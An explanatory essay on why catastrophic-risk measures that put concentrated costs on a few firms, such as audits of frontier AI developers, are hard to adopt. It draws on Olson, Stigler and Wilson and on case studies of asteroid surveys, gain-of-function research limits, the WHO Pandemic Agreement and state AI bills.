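# Why catastrophic-risk measures that burden particular firms are hard to adopt, and what changes their prospects

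## Why a cost that falls on a few actors matters in politics

To lower the risk of a catastrophe such as a pandemic, the loss of the ozone layer or an accident with an advanced AI system, governments can fund research, set up monitoring or invite voluntary pledges, none of which restricts anyone. They can also oblige particular firms to stop doing something, or to pay for audits, licences or damage. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, make a similar distinction for AI between policies that restrict an activity and policies that enable one. Economists and political scientists have argued since the 1960s about why measures that burden a few firms meet so much resistance, and how some of them pass anyway.

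Suppose a legislature is considering two bills that would reduce the chance of an AI disaster by the same amount. The research bill spends $1.5 billion of tax revenue on safety studies. The audit bill makes five named companies stop their largest training runs until outside auditors approve them, which costs each company $300 million in delays and fees, or $1.5 billion in total. The bills have the same total cost and benefit, but their political prospects differ because the research bill spreads the cost across 130 million households, at about $11.50 each, while the audit bill puts it all on five companies.

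The five companies are frontier developers, companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Laws usually define them by the amount of computation used in training, and sometimes also by revenue. They face a concentrated cost, one that falls mostly on a few actors, each of which loses enough to make resistance worthwhile. They are also identifiable actors, meaning that they know before adoption that they will bear the cost. The households would receive a diffuse benefit, a gain spread across so many people that hardly any of them has reason to fight for it. Political feasibility is the probability that a government adopts a measure and that the measure stays in force, given a serious attempt to pass it.

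Feasibility depends heavily on veto points, the stages at which one person or body can stop a measure, such as a committee, a Senate filibuster or a governor's signature. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, in 2024, then signed its lighter successor, SB 53, a year later. *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, a Princeton teaching chapter on interest groups, lists several committees, floor votes in two chambers, the filibuster, the president's veto and the courts as hurdles for a US federal bill, with more for any agency rule that follows. Because supporters must win at every point, an opponent can concentrate on one. If a bill has an independent 80% chance at each of seven points, its overall chance is 0.8 to the seventh power, about 21%. If an opponent then wins over one committee chairman and cuts the odds at that point to 40%, the overall chance halves to about 10.5%.

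### Olson's argument

The American economist Mancur Olson gave the standard explanation of which groups organize to influence policy. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), he argued that a large group with a common interest often fails to act on it because each member can benefit without contributing, which economists call free riding. This is less of a problem in small groups whose members each have a lot at stake.

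Suppose an audit bill is worth $30 to each household, or $3.9 billion in total, and costs five companies $300 million each, or $1.5 billion in total. Each company then has far more at stake than any household. One company considers spending $10 million on lobbyists, expert reports or election campaigns, and expects this to cut the bill's chance of passing by 10 percentage points. Its expected saving is $30 million, or $3 for every dollar spent.

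If money works just as well for the other side, a $10 million campaign for the bill would cost each household 8 cents and be worth $3 to it in expectation, a far better bargain than the company's. But a household that contributes its 8 cents raises the probability of passage by less than one in a billion, which is worth a few hundred-millionths of a dollar to it. If the others pay and it does not, it still gets its $3. Since no household gains by contributing, the campaign is never funded.

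Most households will not work out how a proposal would affect them. The Chicago economist George Stigler pointed out in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that learning this takes a voter time, and that when the sum at stake is small, the time is worth more than the knowledge. A voter also has little reason to study any one of hundreds of bills because misjudging it would hardly affect the outcome, whereas a shopper who picks the wrong product bears the loss himself and learns from it.

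Companies free ride too. The $10 million campaign in the example also protects the company's four rivals, which together save $120 million in expectation and may contribute nothing. The company still pays for the campaign because its own expected saving is $30 million. If the same $1.5 billion loss were spread over a thousand small firms, each would lose $1.5 million, expect to save $150,000 from the campaign, and leave it to somebody else. The likelihood of resistance therefore depends much more on the loss per actor than on the total. Stigler also guessed that a more concentrated industry can put more into a campaign for legislation, though he admitted that economists had no satisfactory theory of how groups behave.

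None of this depends on whether the bill is good. If the benefit were $5 a household, the total would be $650 million and the audit bill would cost more than it was worth, but the company's calculation would be the same. Its lobbying is evidence that it expects to lose money, but very weak evidence about whether the public would gain.

*Assessing the Lay of the Land* describes a case in which an organised group defeated a measure with majority support. About 80% of both Democrats and Republicans in the United States favour stronger background checks on people who buy guns at gun shows, but Congress has voted the idea down several times. The chapter attributes this to the National Rifle Association, which lobbies for gun owners and manufacturers. The example fits Olson's argument slightly awkwardly, since the association has a mass membership, which by his reasoning should be hard to assemble.

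### How industries obtain the regulation they want

Stigler thought industries seek regulation more often than they fight it, contrary to what one might expect from Olson. He wrote that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. Control over who may enter the market is usually worth more to an industry than cash from the government, because cash attracts newcomers who want a share. Stigler's example was the Civil Aeronautics Board, the US airline regulator, which had not allowed in any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938. Politicians supply such favours because parties need votes and money. A legislator who turns down ten large industries makes ten determined enemies, while most of the voters he has saved a few dollars each will not notice.

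The result is usually called regulatory capture, in which a rule or regulator comes to serve the regulated industry, or part of it, rather than the public.

Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that US states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks had begun to take freight from the railways. Texas and Louisiana allowed a payload of 14,000 pounds on trucks that served a single railway station, but only 7,000 on trucks that served two or more and so competed with the trains. Across 48 states, limits on four-wheel trucks were looser where farmers owned more trucks, where average rail hauls were longer (trucks competed less well over long distances) and where the roads were better. These three factors accounted for about half of the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. In a companion study of when states began to license occupations,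 more than half of the estimated effects were statistically insignificant. Even the four-wheel result shows the railways sharing influence with farmers and with a public that cared about its roads, so the railways did not get everything they wanted.

Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist, built that compromise into the theory in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976). His regulator wants political support, which rises with the industry's profits and falls as consumers pay higher prices. At the competitive price, a small increase adds a good deal of profit and causes little resentment, so the regulator allows it. Near the monopoly price, where profit peaks, a further increase adds almost no profit but consumers still resent it, so the regulator stops somewhere below that price. Producers therefore usually get part of what they want, and a change in how strongly either side feels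 will shift the outcome. Applied to safety rules, this reasoning suggests that officials will tend to settle on something weaker than a fully informed public would choose and stronger than the firms would like.

The economic theory also persuaded many lawyers. *Politics of Unregulation*, a law-review article, sums up the empirical work on regulatory programmes as finding large social costs, small public benefits and frequent transfers to a specific group. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) applies Olson and Stigler to AI and concludes that the largest technology companies will shape the rules written for them, so technology-specific laws will entrench incumbents. He would rely instead on general tort, contract and fraud law.

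That is a serious objection to the audit bill, and it rests on the same premise as the prediction that the five companies will block the bill. Firms with concentrated stakes will spend money on influence at every stage, so they may try to kill a bill and then, when it looks certain to pass, try to write it. Dickinson's remedy, a tort claim for damages, suits catastrophic risk less well because it requires a harm that has already happened, a plaintiff who survived it and a defendant rich enough to pay.

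### Wilson's four types, and how laws with concentrated costs pass

Stigler's rule does not hold everywhere. If it did, the United States would have almost no environmental law, because the millions of people who breathe air would always lose to the few dozen companies that pollute it. The political scientist James Q. Wilson thought the capture theorists had mistaken one pattern for the only one. According to Contemporary Thinkers' *The Politics of Regulation*, he sent his students into government agencies in the late 1970s to test the theory, and he published the results in a 1980 book of the same name. In its introduction, partly reprinted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2013), Wilson criticizes the theory as too narrow, pointing out that if airlines try to capture the Civil Aeronautics Board, professors will presumably try to capture the National Science Foundation.

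Wilson sorted policies by whether the benefits and the costs are each concentrated on a few or spread over many.

| Type of politics | Benefits | Costs | Example | Usual pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client | Concentrated | Spread | US sugar price supports | Growers lobby hard; shoppers do not notice |
| Interest group | Concentrated | Concentrated | Workplace safety rules | Unions and employers fight it out |
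| Majoritarian | Spread | Spread | Creation of Social Security, 1935 | Neither side is well organised; parties and public mood decide |
| Entrepreneurial | Spread | Concentrated | US car safety law, 1966 | Opponents start with the advantage; someone has to rouse the public |

The audit bill is an example of entrepreneurial politics. The research bill is harder to classify. Taxpayers would bear its cost without noticing, but universities and laboratories would receive the money, and Stigler remarked on the "masterful skill" with which American education obtained federal funds. If such recipients organise, the research bill becomes client politics, the easiest kind to pass. If they do not, it may languish for lack of a sponsor, even though it restricts no one and so faces no opposition. *Assessing the Lay of the Land* gives asteroid defence as an example: a programme to find and divert dangerous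 asteroids has no real opponents, but no well-organised supporters either.

Wilson's main contribution was to explain how the entrepreneurial type ever succeeds. It needs a policy entrepreneur, who puts in the effort that no ordinary beneficiary would and finds a way to make politicians fear the unorganised. The classic example is the car safety law. In 1965 Ralph Nader, then a little-known lawyer, published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, a book that blamed American carmakers for dangerous designs. General Motors hired private detectives to look into his life. The press found out, and in March 1966 the company's president apologised to Nader before a Senate subcommittee, in front of cameras. By September the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act was law, directing the federal government to set safety standards for every new car. The few very large carmakers had little of their usual influence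 that summer, and no member of either chamber voted against the bill on its passage.

In *Strange Bedfellows Make Normal Politics* (1998), the political scientist R. Shep Melnick draws on the work of his colleague R. Douglas Arnold to explain why Nader's method lasted. Nader labelled votes in Congress as for or against consumers, newspapers spread the labels, and rival candidates used them. He did not organise consumers themselves, which would have been nearly impossible. After he had roused an inattentive public a few times, he rarely needed to do it again, because legislators had learned to expect it. Environmental groups copied the technique with the Dirty Dozen, a list of the legislators with the worst voting records.

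Politicians can also be the entrepreneurs. In 1970 President Nixon and Senator Edmund Muskie, the leading contender for the Democratic presidential nomination, each wanted credit for clean air. Nixon proposed binding national standards. Muskie, whom activists had criticised as too soft, responded with a bill that required a 90% cut in emissions from new cars, and Nixon signed it. The carmakers had as much at stake as before, but both politicians saw more votes in hurting the industry than in sparing it.

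Melnick calls Olson's model seriously incomplete rather than wrong, and the growth of environmental groups supports his view. The Sierra Club grew from 180,000 members in 1980 to about 553,000 by 1990. Some joined for the calendars and discounts, the sort of private reward that Olson's theory allows for, and foundations provided early funding for several of the newer advocacy groups. But Melnick thinks the groups kept going because people believed in the cause, which a calculation in dollars leaves out. He also finds that the public is easiest to rouse when the benefits are wide and the costs fall on outsiders or the very rich, which should encourage anyone drafting the audit bill. Five wealthy companies would be strong opponents, but they would also give the bill's supporters a target to campaign against, which a tax on 130 million households would not.

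*Assessing the Lay of the Land* concludes that a programme usually cannot pass when only its opponents are organised. The car safety law and the Clean Air Act are famous partly because they are exceptions. Nobody has good numbers on how often such programmes pass. The chapter charts the odds under each type of politics, but says the chart is not based on data. The best study it could find, by Paul Burstein in 2014, followed a random sample of proposals in the 1989–90 Congress. Most of them failed, and no lobbying tactic predicted success well, but Burstein did not record who was organised on each side.

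The chapter also criticises the typology itself. Wilson treats the spread of costs as a given feature of a policy that shapes its politics, but politicians decide who pays, often in response to lobbying. In the example at the start, they could fund the audits through general taxes or a small levy on every user of AI, which would remove the concentrated cost before the vote. The chapter therefore sorts issues by which side is organised. This is closer to the cause but harder to know in advance, so a drafter who has not yet chosen a design still has to start with who would lose and how much.

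### What is special about catastrophic risk

The car safety law had a major advantage over most measures against catastrophe, because close to 50,000 people a year were already dying on American roads. Many people knew a victim, victims' families could testify, and each year's death count would show whether the new standards worked.

The $30 in the invented example is a different sort of benefit because no household ever receives it. If a disaster would cost a household $300,000 and the audit bill lowers its probability by one in ten thousand, the household's expected gain is $30. In 9,999 cases out of 10,000 the law changes nothing, because the disaster either was not coming or comes anyway. In the remaining case the law prevents the disaster, but nobody can tell this apart from the cases in which none was coming. The beneficiaries are therefore statistical, and nobody, including them, can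 find out who they are. *Assessing the Lay of the Land* makes a similar point about the future victims of gun violence, who cannot organise because they do not yet know who they are.

Politicians get little reward for preventing a disaster, because voters thank or punish officials when they can trace a condition back to what those officials did, and a disaster that never happens gives them nothing to trace. The companies' $300 million cost, meanwhile, is itemized in this year's accounts, and their managers can cite it at a hearing.

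Many of the people who would benefit from a lower risk of extinction or collapse are also not born yet. Counting them could multiply the audit bill's estimated benefit a hundredfold, but it would not bring senators any more letters. Unlike Olson's households, which could act if they chose to, future people cannot vote, give money or join anything.

Some factors favor these measures. A catastrophe would affect legislators and company directors too. Groups funded by donors who believe in a cause benefit from large and frightening threats, and Melnick observes that dependence on such donors practically guarantees an apocalyptic message. That message can exaggerate a risk as easily as it can draw attention to a neglected one, and opponents of a rule are entitled to ask which is happening. Even so, advocates must build support on fear of something that has never happened, whereas advocates in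 1966 could point to crash victims.

### Conflict at home or free riding between states

Scholars of climate policy long applied Olson's argument to countries. On this view, a state that cuts its emissions bears the whole cost but shares the benefit with the world, so every state waits for the others to act, and the solution is a treaty that binds them all. Aklin and Mildenberger (2020), in *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma*, reject this as the main explanation. They argue that if free riding governed climate policy, states would match one another's efforts and would do little until a formal agreement restrained free riders. They find that the evidence supports neither expectation. In their view, the decisive conflict is within each country, between the groups that gain from climate policy and the groups that lose by it.

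Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Global Climate Policy and Collective Action*, dispute Aklin and Mildenberger's argument, and free riding is indeed hard to test for. In a simple model of a public good, a state that free rides still does something, because it receives part of the benefit, and it may do less when others do more. Action without a treaty and a failure to match other states' efforts would therefore not rule out free riding. Aklin and Mildenberger's reply, *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics* (2023), maintains that the evidence for free riding is still missing. Their claim that domestic losers can block a policy whatever other countries do holds up better against the criticism than their claim that free riding explains little.

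The disagreement matters because any rule for frontier developers will face the objection that foreign rivals will carry on while domestic firms stand still. An international agreement would remove the obstacle if it is foreign competition, but would help much less if it is the burden of complying. A treaty that bound every foreign developer to the same audits would protect the sales that the five companies had feared losing abroad. Each company would still have to pay for the audits and wait out the delay, and would still get back $3 for every dollar it spent opposing a $300 million cost.

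## What happened to earlier measures that did and did not restrict anyone

If Olson is right, a measure that restricts nobody should pass easily, while one that burdens a few firms should stall. Past cases can test this if we compare measures against the same danger, some of which restricted someone and some of which did not. Such comparisons are possible for dangerous pathogens, pandemics and AI. Comparing an asteroid survey with a licence for AI developers would prove little, because the dangers differ as much as the burdens do. The search for asteroids has no restrictive counterpart, but it shows how a measure fares when nobody opposes it.

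### The search for asteroids

In 1998 Congress told NASA to find 90% of the near-Earth objects at least a kilometre wide within ten years. Near-Earth objects are asteroids and comets that pass within about 28 million miles of Earth's orbit, and one a kilometre wide could threaten civilisation. NASA reached that target. In 2005 Congress set a harder target of finding 90% of the objects at least 140 metres wide by 2020. According to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA's New NEO Mission Will Substantially Reduce Time to Find Hazardous Asteroids*, NASA was not close to meeting it.

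No industry had a reason to fight either mandate, but the second was short of money and poorly managed. An expert committee quoted by SpaceNews found that Congress had assigned the task without providing specific funds for it. The survey's annual budget grew from $4 million in 2009 to $40 million in 2014, but NASA's inspector general still found the work understaffed and badly coordinated, according to The Japan Times' *NASA's hunt for dangerous asteroids faltering despite 10-fold budget hike* (2014). That $40 million was only about 31 cents per American household. In a 2020 audit, the NASA Office of Inspector General blamed NASA itself for having "consistently underfunded" the programme, and did not expect the programme to meet its target until 2040 unless it got much more money for an infrared space telescope.

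That December, NASA delayed a decision on the telescope for budget reasons it did not explain, as Dreier reported in *NASA Abruptly Delays a Critical Planetary Defense Mission* (2020). NASA now plans to launch the telescope in September 2027, seven years after the deadline, and the telescope will then need at least five years to scan the sky. Universe Today's *The Asteroid Hunter* reports that there are about 25,000 near-Earth asteroids over 140 metres, of which astronomers have found fewer than half.

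Asteroid funding has better prospects when it goes to a particular recipient. For 2026, the White House proposed ending OSIRIS-APEX, a $200 million mission to the asteroid Apophis led by the University of Arizona. The university knew exactly what it would lose, unlike the people whom an undetected asteroid might kill. According to the Tucson news report *Trump's NASA cuts would leave U of A asteroid mission dead*, university officials lobbied Congress with help from a Republican representative and a Democratic senator, and Congress restored part of the funding. The White House then proposed the same cut for 2027.

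### Watching for pathogens and limiting research on them

In September 2020 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention launched a national programme to test sewage for the coronavirus. Taxpayers fund it, and it doesn't require any laboratory to stop any of its work. The programme started within months of the pandemic's onset, though the pandemic itself must have helped at least as much as the fact that no particular firm had to pay.

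In October 2014 the US government paused new funding for gain-of-function research on influenza and the SARS and MERS coronaviruses. Gain-of-function research alters a virus or other agent so that it spreads more easily, causes worse disease or infects new hosts, usually to learn how the agent might evolve or to help design vaccines. An accident with such an agent could start a pandemic. The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and reviewed proposals case by case instead.

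The restriction came back in May 2025, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended federal funding for potentially dangerous gain-of-function work. The National Institutes of Health, the main funder of US medical research, issued a notice within days and another in June about ending or suspending projects, according to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) followed on 20 July 2026. It bars federal money for any experiment with a substantial risk of producing one of seven outcomes, such as a more transmissible agent or one that defeats a vaccine, if the result could do significant harm to society. Work that could produce such an outcome may receive federal money only after an independent board confirms that it falls outside the ban. Researchers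 and institutions that break the rules can lose their grants and be barred from federal life-science funding for up to five years.

CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes the American Society for Microbiology (ASM), which thinks the policy's broad categories will hamper the response to future outbreaks. ASM would prefer investment in safer facilities and training. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) describes similar worries among infectious disease and biosafety experts. ASM has an interest because some of its members would lose grants, but a ban that slowed work on vaccines would also harm everyone else.

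This restriction had identifiable losers and took effect almost at once, while an asteroid survey with no losers fell decades behind. The president could act alone because the government was paying for the research, so his order avoided the veto points that a bill would have faced. The researchers stood to lose a great deal, but they had far less to spend on politics than a large company has.

The policy does not prohibit privately funded experiments, and according to a footnote in it, stopping all such work would take a statute. Presidents can also reverse one another's policies. Since 2014 the government has paused the funding, restored it, and issued a new oversight policy, in 2024, which it replaced in 2026.

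With DNA synthesis, too, officials could attach a condition to public money much more easily than Congress could impose a duty on a whole industry. Companies that make DNA to order could unknowingly sell a customer the pieces of a dangerous virus. To guard against this, they can screen both the ordered sequence and the customer. The US government published voluntary screening guidance in 2010. In 2024 the Biden administration told federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen, though President Trump ordered that rule revised in 2025. The Securing Gene Synthesis Act, a 2023 bill, would have required suppliers generally to screen, but it died without a floor vote.

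### The Pandemic Agreement and its missing annex

The World Health Assembly, the governing body of the World Health Organization (WHO), adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, after more than three years of talks. WHO describes it as legally binding. Negotiators reached agreement partly by leaving the most disputed subject, pathogen access and benefit sharing, to an annex they would write later.

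The annex is meant to set the terms of an exchange in which countries quickly share samples and genetic sequences of pathogens that might cause a pandemic, and receive a fair share of the vaccines, tests and drugs that companies develop from them. The agreement sets a target for participating manufacturers to make 20% of their production of these goods available to WHO during a pandemic, at least half of it as a donation. For a vaccine maker this is a concentrated cost, and it would come when demand was highest.

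The dispute is largely between governments. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reports that developed countries want researchers and companies to be able to use pathogen sequences anonymously. If WHO does not know who used a sequence, it cannot hold that user to its obligations, and developing countries would share their data with no guarantee of getting vaccines in return. The two sides also disagree about whether users must sign enforceable contracts.

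The annex was due in May 2026, but member states asked for more time. Another round of talks in September also ended without consensus, according to *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), a report for the advocacy group Third World Network. The target date is now May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

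The main agreement is stuck too, because countries cannot sign or ratify it until the annex is finished, according to a WHO statement reproduced in Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations*. The agreement would count as a success in a tally of adopted measures, but it does not bind anyone yet. Negotiators made adoption possible by postponing the burdensome part, but they did not remove the obstacle.

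### AI institutes, promises and limits

Governments created AI safety institutes with little controversy. These public bodies test advanced models and study their risks. Britain and the United States announced theirs in November 2023. The institutes rely on developers to cooperate and cannot order them to stop anything. The British body is now called the AI Security Institute, and the American one is called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

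The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is also voluntary and restricts no one against their will. President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed it on 29 September 2026, and the Associated Press reported that month that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It resembles the audit bill in the earlier example, except that no court can enforce it. A company that finds an audit too expensive can break its promise, with some damage to its reputation.

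Binding limits on AI development are rare. Laws in California, New York and the European Union mostly require developers to assess risks, publish safety plans and report incidents, and do not make them stop training. AI policy fits the expected pattern quite well, although the institutes and the accord are much smaller interventions than a halt to training would be. They may have been easier to adopt as much because they require little as because of who has to comply.

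| Measure | Date | Who pays | Main opponents | Time to adoption | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of asteroids over 140 m (US) | 2005 | Taxpayers | None organised | Under two years | Missed the 2020 deadline; fewer than half found |
| Sewage testing for disease (US) | 2020 | Taxpayers | None organised | Months | National programme set up |
| Pause in gain-of-function funding (US) | 2014 | Researchers | Some virologists | About three years after the first public outcry | Lifted in 2017 |
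| Ban on funding dangerous gain-of-function research (US) | 2025–26 | Researchers and their institutions | ASM and other experts | Suspension at once; full policy after 14 months | Implementation set for mid-November 2026; private research not banned |
| Compulsory DNA synthesis screening (US) | 2023 bill | DNA suppliers | No single organised campaign | Not adopted | Bill died; weaker condition on federal funds under revision |
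| WHO Pandemic Agreement | 2025 | Mostly governments | Some governments | Over three years | Adopted; not open for signature |
| Annex on pathogens and benefits | Due 2026 | Drug manufacturers; countries that share pathogens | Governments divided | Still under negotiation | Postponed to May 2027 |
| AI safety institutes (UK and US) | 2023 | Taxpayers | None organised at the start | Months | Operating under new names |
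| White House Accord (US) | 2026 | Signatory companies, by choice | Few | No vote needed | Signed; unenforceable |
| Binding limits on AI development | 2024 onwards | Frontier developers | Many developers and some governments | Varies | Few adopted; most laws require disclosure |

We cannot reliably estimate a pass rate from ten well-known cases. They do suggest that when someone has to pay for a measure, it is harder to adopt if it needs a legislature or an international agreement, and that this matters less if an executive controls the money. They also show that a measure can be harder to carry out than to adopt. The asteroid mandate has been law for over twenty years and still has not produced the catalogue it requires.

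### Why measures without opponents go short of money

Officials who fund precautions usually want credit for them. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) tested whether American voters give it. The study compared federal relief paid after natural disasters with spending on preparedness, such as flood control, in US counties over the presidential elections from 1988 to 2004.

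For each county, they measured spending per person in the three years before an election and estimated how the vote for the president's party changed with that spending. They controlled for disaster damage, the party's previous result, lasting differences between counties and national swings from one election to the next. The estimate therefore compares each county with itself, testing whether the president's party did better than usual there after more money than usual had arrived.

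Relief spending won votes for the president's party. An increase from $1 to $10 per person was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points, or roughly $27,000 of relief for each extra vote. The estimated effect of preparedness spending was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the data were precise enough to reject the hypothesis that it had the same effect as relief.

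The preparedness spending that voters ignored was a good investment. Healy and Malhotra estimated that a 1% increase in this spending over two election cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by 0.105%. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, so this saved about $49.4 million. The increase cost $6.7 million, so each dollar prevented about $7.37 of damage in one cycle. Adding the savings from later years, discounted at 4% a year and reduced by 6% a year as the defences wore out, brought the total to about $15 per dollar.

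The $15 estimate is uncertain. Its standard error implies that the saving in a single cycle could plausibly be anywhere from about $1.60 to $13, not counting uncertainty about the discount and wear rates. The estimate is also an average, so if the government already pays for the most urgent projects, the next dollar will save less than the average dollar did. Even so, the federal government spent $3.05 billion a year on relief between 1985 and 2004 and only $195 million on preparedness, a ratio of nearly 16 to 1.

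The evidence suggests that voters fail to reward preparedness at least partly because its benefits are shared, and not simply because they don't value foresight. When Healy and Malhotra split relief into types, they found that voters rewarded only payments made directly to individuals, such as compensation to farmers for lost crops. Relief spending on shared benefits, such as clearing debris, had no detectable effect on votes. Preparedness consists mainly of shared benefits, so for that reason alone it would win few votes. It is unclear from the study whether voters would reward preparedness paid to them as individuals, because the margin of error on that estimate was about twice the effect of direct relief. The delay before a project is finished explains little, since voters were just as indifferent to projects that began and ended within one presidential term.

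A research programme on AI safety or a catalogue of asteroids offers only shared benefits, so a politician who funds one should expect to gain few votes from it. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) describes later research which found that people oppose preparedness spending because they know little about its advantages, rather than because they have never lived through a disaster. Telling voters about those advantages might therefore increase support a little, although, as Stigler pointed out, most voters have little reason to look for the information themselves.

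Organisations that receive money from a budget may do more to support it than voters will, as the Arizona mission showed. But a university or laboratory may care more about its own project than about the most useful one.

### Which state AI bills become law

US state legislatures have considered thousands of AI bills, which should allow a better test than ten case studies. *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026) reports that states enacted 136 of the 1,136 AI bills introduced in 2025, or 12%. Only 26 of the 136 directly regulated AI companies. In a wider set of 276 laws enacted between 2023 and 2025, 33 placed specific duties on developers or deployers of AI systems, and those 33 came from just 12 states. The rest included budgets for training and research, and many laws against deepfakes (faked images or recordings of real people). Hayden opposes sweeping federal preemption (the displacement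 of state law by federal law), and a small number of binding laws supports his case that states have not created a confusing patchwork.

These figures are shares of the laws that passed. To tell whether bills that regulate companies fail more often, one also needs to know how many such bills legislators introduced. Langehennig and Roney (2026), in *Regulate, Promote, or Study?*, come closer to providing that number. They identified 3,124 state AI bills and used a language model, with human checks, to sort them by purpose. They classed 61.7% as regulatory and about a quarter as purely procedural, meaning that those bills set up task forces, studies or reports without substantive policy.

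The two sources appear to define regulation differently, so combining them almost certainly overstates the gap in pass rates between regulatory bills and other bills. If 61.7% of the 1,136 bills of 2025 were regulatory, there were about 700 of them. The 26 laws that regulate AI companies would then imply a pass rate of under 4%, against 25% for all other bills (110 laws out of about 435 bills). But Langehennig and Roney presumably count a ban on malicious deepfakes as regulatory, while Hayden may not count it as a rule for AI companies. An unknown number of the 110 laws therefore belong with the 700 regulatory bills. A sound comparison would sort introduced and enacted bills by the same definition of burden.

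Even perfectly measured pass rates would be misleading, because sponsors consider a bill's chances when deciding how strict to make it. Suppose that half of all legislatures are friendly to AI regulation and half are hostile. In a friendly one, a bill with compulsory audits has a 30% chance of passing and a bill that only requires a published safety plan has a 70% chance. In a hostile one, the chances are 5% and 45%. Requiring audits instead of only a published plan therefore lowers a bill's chance of passing by 40 percentage points in either kind of legislature.

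Now suppose that sponsors in the friendly legislatures propose audits, while those in the hostile ones expect audits to fail and propose safety plans instead. Overall, 30% of the audit bills pass and 45% of the safety-plan bills do, a gap of only 15 points. That is less than half of the real effect, because sponsors proposed audits only in the legislatures most likely to accept them.

Failed bills can also make strictness look more damaging than it is for a bill with serious backing, because some sponsors introduce a severe bill for publicity, or to open a negotiation, and never expect it to pass. The most ambitious ideas may never become bills at all, so they are missing from the count of failures.

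The same choices shaped the cases in the table. The Pandemic Agreement passed after negotiators had removed the hardest bargain from the text. The White House Accord attracted signatories partly because it had no legal force. To see how a burden affects a proposal's chances, a researcher can follow the proposal through its amendments and record what the sponsor removed, at whose request, and which votes changed afterwards. Researchers can also compare near-identical bills in different states. California's SB 1047 and SB 53 make a fairly good comparison because the same senator sponsored both and the same governor decided on them, though a year of AI news came between his veto of the first and his signing of the second.

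## Working out who would pay and how hard they would resist

Sponsors who match a bill's strictness to its chances of passing have to estimate those chances before they write it, and opponents need the same estimate to decide where to focus their effort. One workable procedure is to list everyone who would pay, estimate what each would lose, discount the losses they claim, and count the veto points. The last step is to judge whether the money the losers can spend will outweigh the likely public attention.

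### What each payer would lose

The firms that a bill covers would pay, and so would those that depend on them. If a law delays a frontier developer's next model, the cloud company that runs the model earns less, software firms that build on it have to wait, and investors in all of them hold less valuable shares. As Olson's argument implies, the loss to each actor predicts resistance better than the total loss does.

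Suppose a developer has revenue of $65 billion a year. One bill would make it publish a safety framework, a document that sets out how it tests its models and what it will do if a test reveals a danger. Writing the framework, checking it with lawyers and keeping it up to date might cost, say, $3 million. Another bill would let an auditor hold back a new model for three months. If the company expects the model to bring in 10% of its revenue, or $6.5 billion a year, the delay would cost about $1.6 billion, over 500 times as much as the framework.

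In the earlier example, a $10 million campaign cut a bill's chance of passing by 10 percentage points. Such a campaign pays for itself only if the bill would cost the company more than $100 million. Fighting the framework would save $300,000 in expectation, so no company would spend $10 million to do so unless it saw the framework as a first step towards something stricter. Fighting the hold would save about $160 million in expectation, or $16 for every dollar spent.

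The $1.6 billion estimate could be too high, because it counts revenue rather than profit, and because many customers would keep paying for the older model or buy the new one later. If those adjustments removed three quarters of it, the loss would be about $400 million, which is still worth fighting over. The estimate could also be too low, because a rival that the law does not cover might take some customers permanently.

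A company will also consider how often the law would stop it. If it expects auditors to hold back one model in twenty, the expected loss is about $81 million per model, which is below the $100 million mark. But a law lasts for years, and over ten models the expected loss would be about $810 million.

### How far to discount a claimed loss

Firms that oppose a rule have a reason to exaggerate its cost, and legislators rarely have the information to contradict them. The most useful evidence on cost forecasts covers those made by regulators, not firms. *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared agencies' cost predictions for 28 rules with later studies of the actual costs. The agencies had overestimated the total cost of 14 rules and underestimated it for only three.

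That is not a good reason to discount every forecast, because the errors in cost per unit, such as the cost of removing a ton of pollution, followed a different pattern. The two main US agencies in the sample, which regulate the environment and workplace safety, often got unit costs right, and otherwise guessed too high about as often as too low. Their totals were too high largely because the rules achieved less than the agencies had expected. The three economists' working paper, *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (1999), gives the example of a 1976 standard for coke ovens. Industry spent far less on it than the agency had forecast, mainly because compliance was incomplete. Incomplete compliance also reduces a rule's benefits, so a lower cost estimate for such a rule should come with a lower estimate of its benefits.

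Some forecasts failed because firms found cheaper ways to comply. US officials expected that a limit on the chemical hexachlorobenzene in cattle would force farmers to destroy at least 17,000 animals, but the farmers adapted and lost only three. Early industry forecasts for cutting sulphur dioxide from power stations ran as high as $1,500 a ton, but by 1999 a permit to emit a ton cost about $150. Rules that let firms trade permits or pay a fee, as the sulphur dioxide rule did, consistently had lower unit costs than forecast.

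In industry's favour, Harrington and colleagues point out that complaints about cost often delay a rule, and firms use the delay to develop cheaper methods. By the time the rule takes effect, the original cost forecast looks too high, though it may have been about right for a rule that took effect at once.

Counting overestimates can also make honest forecasters look biased. Suppose nine rules in ten cost $70 million and the tenth costs $370 million, and nobody can tell in advance which is which. The average is $100 million, so an agency that predicts $100 million every time is right on average but too high nine times out of ten.

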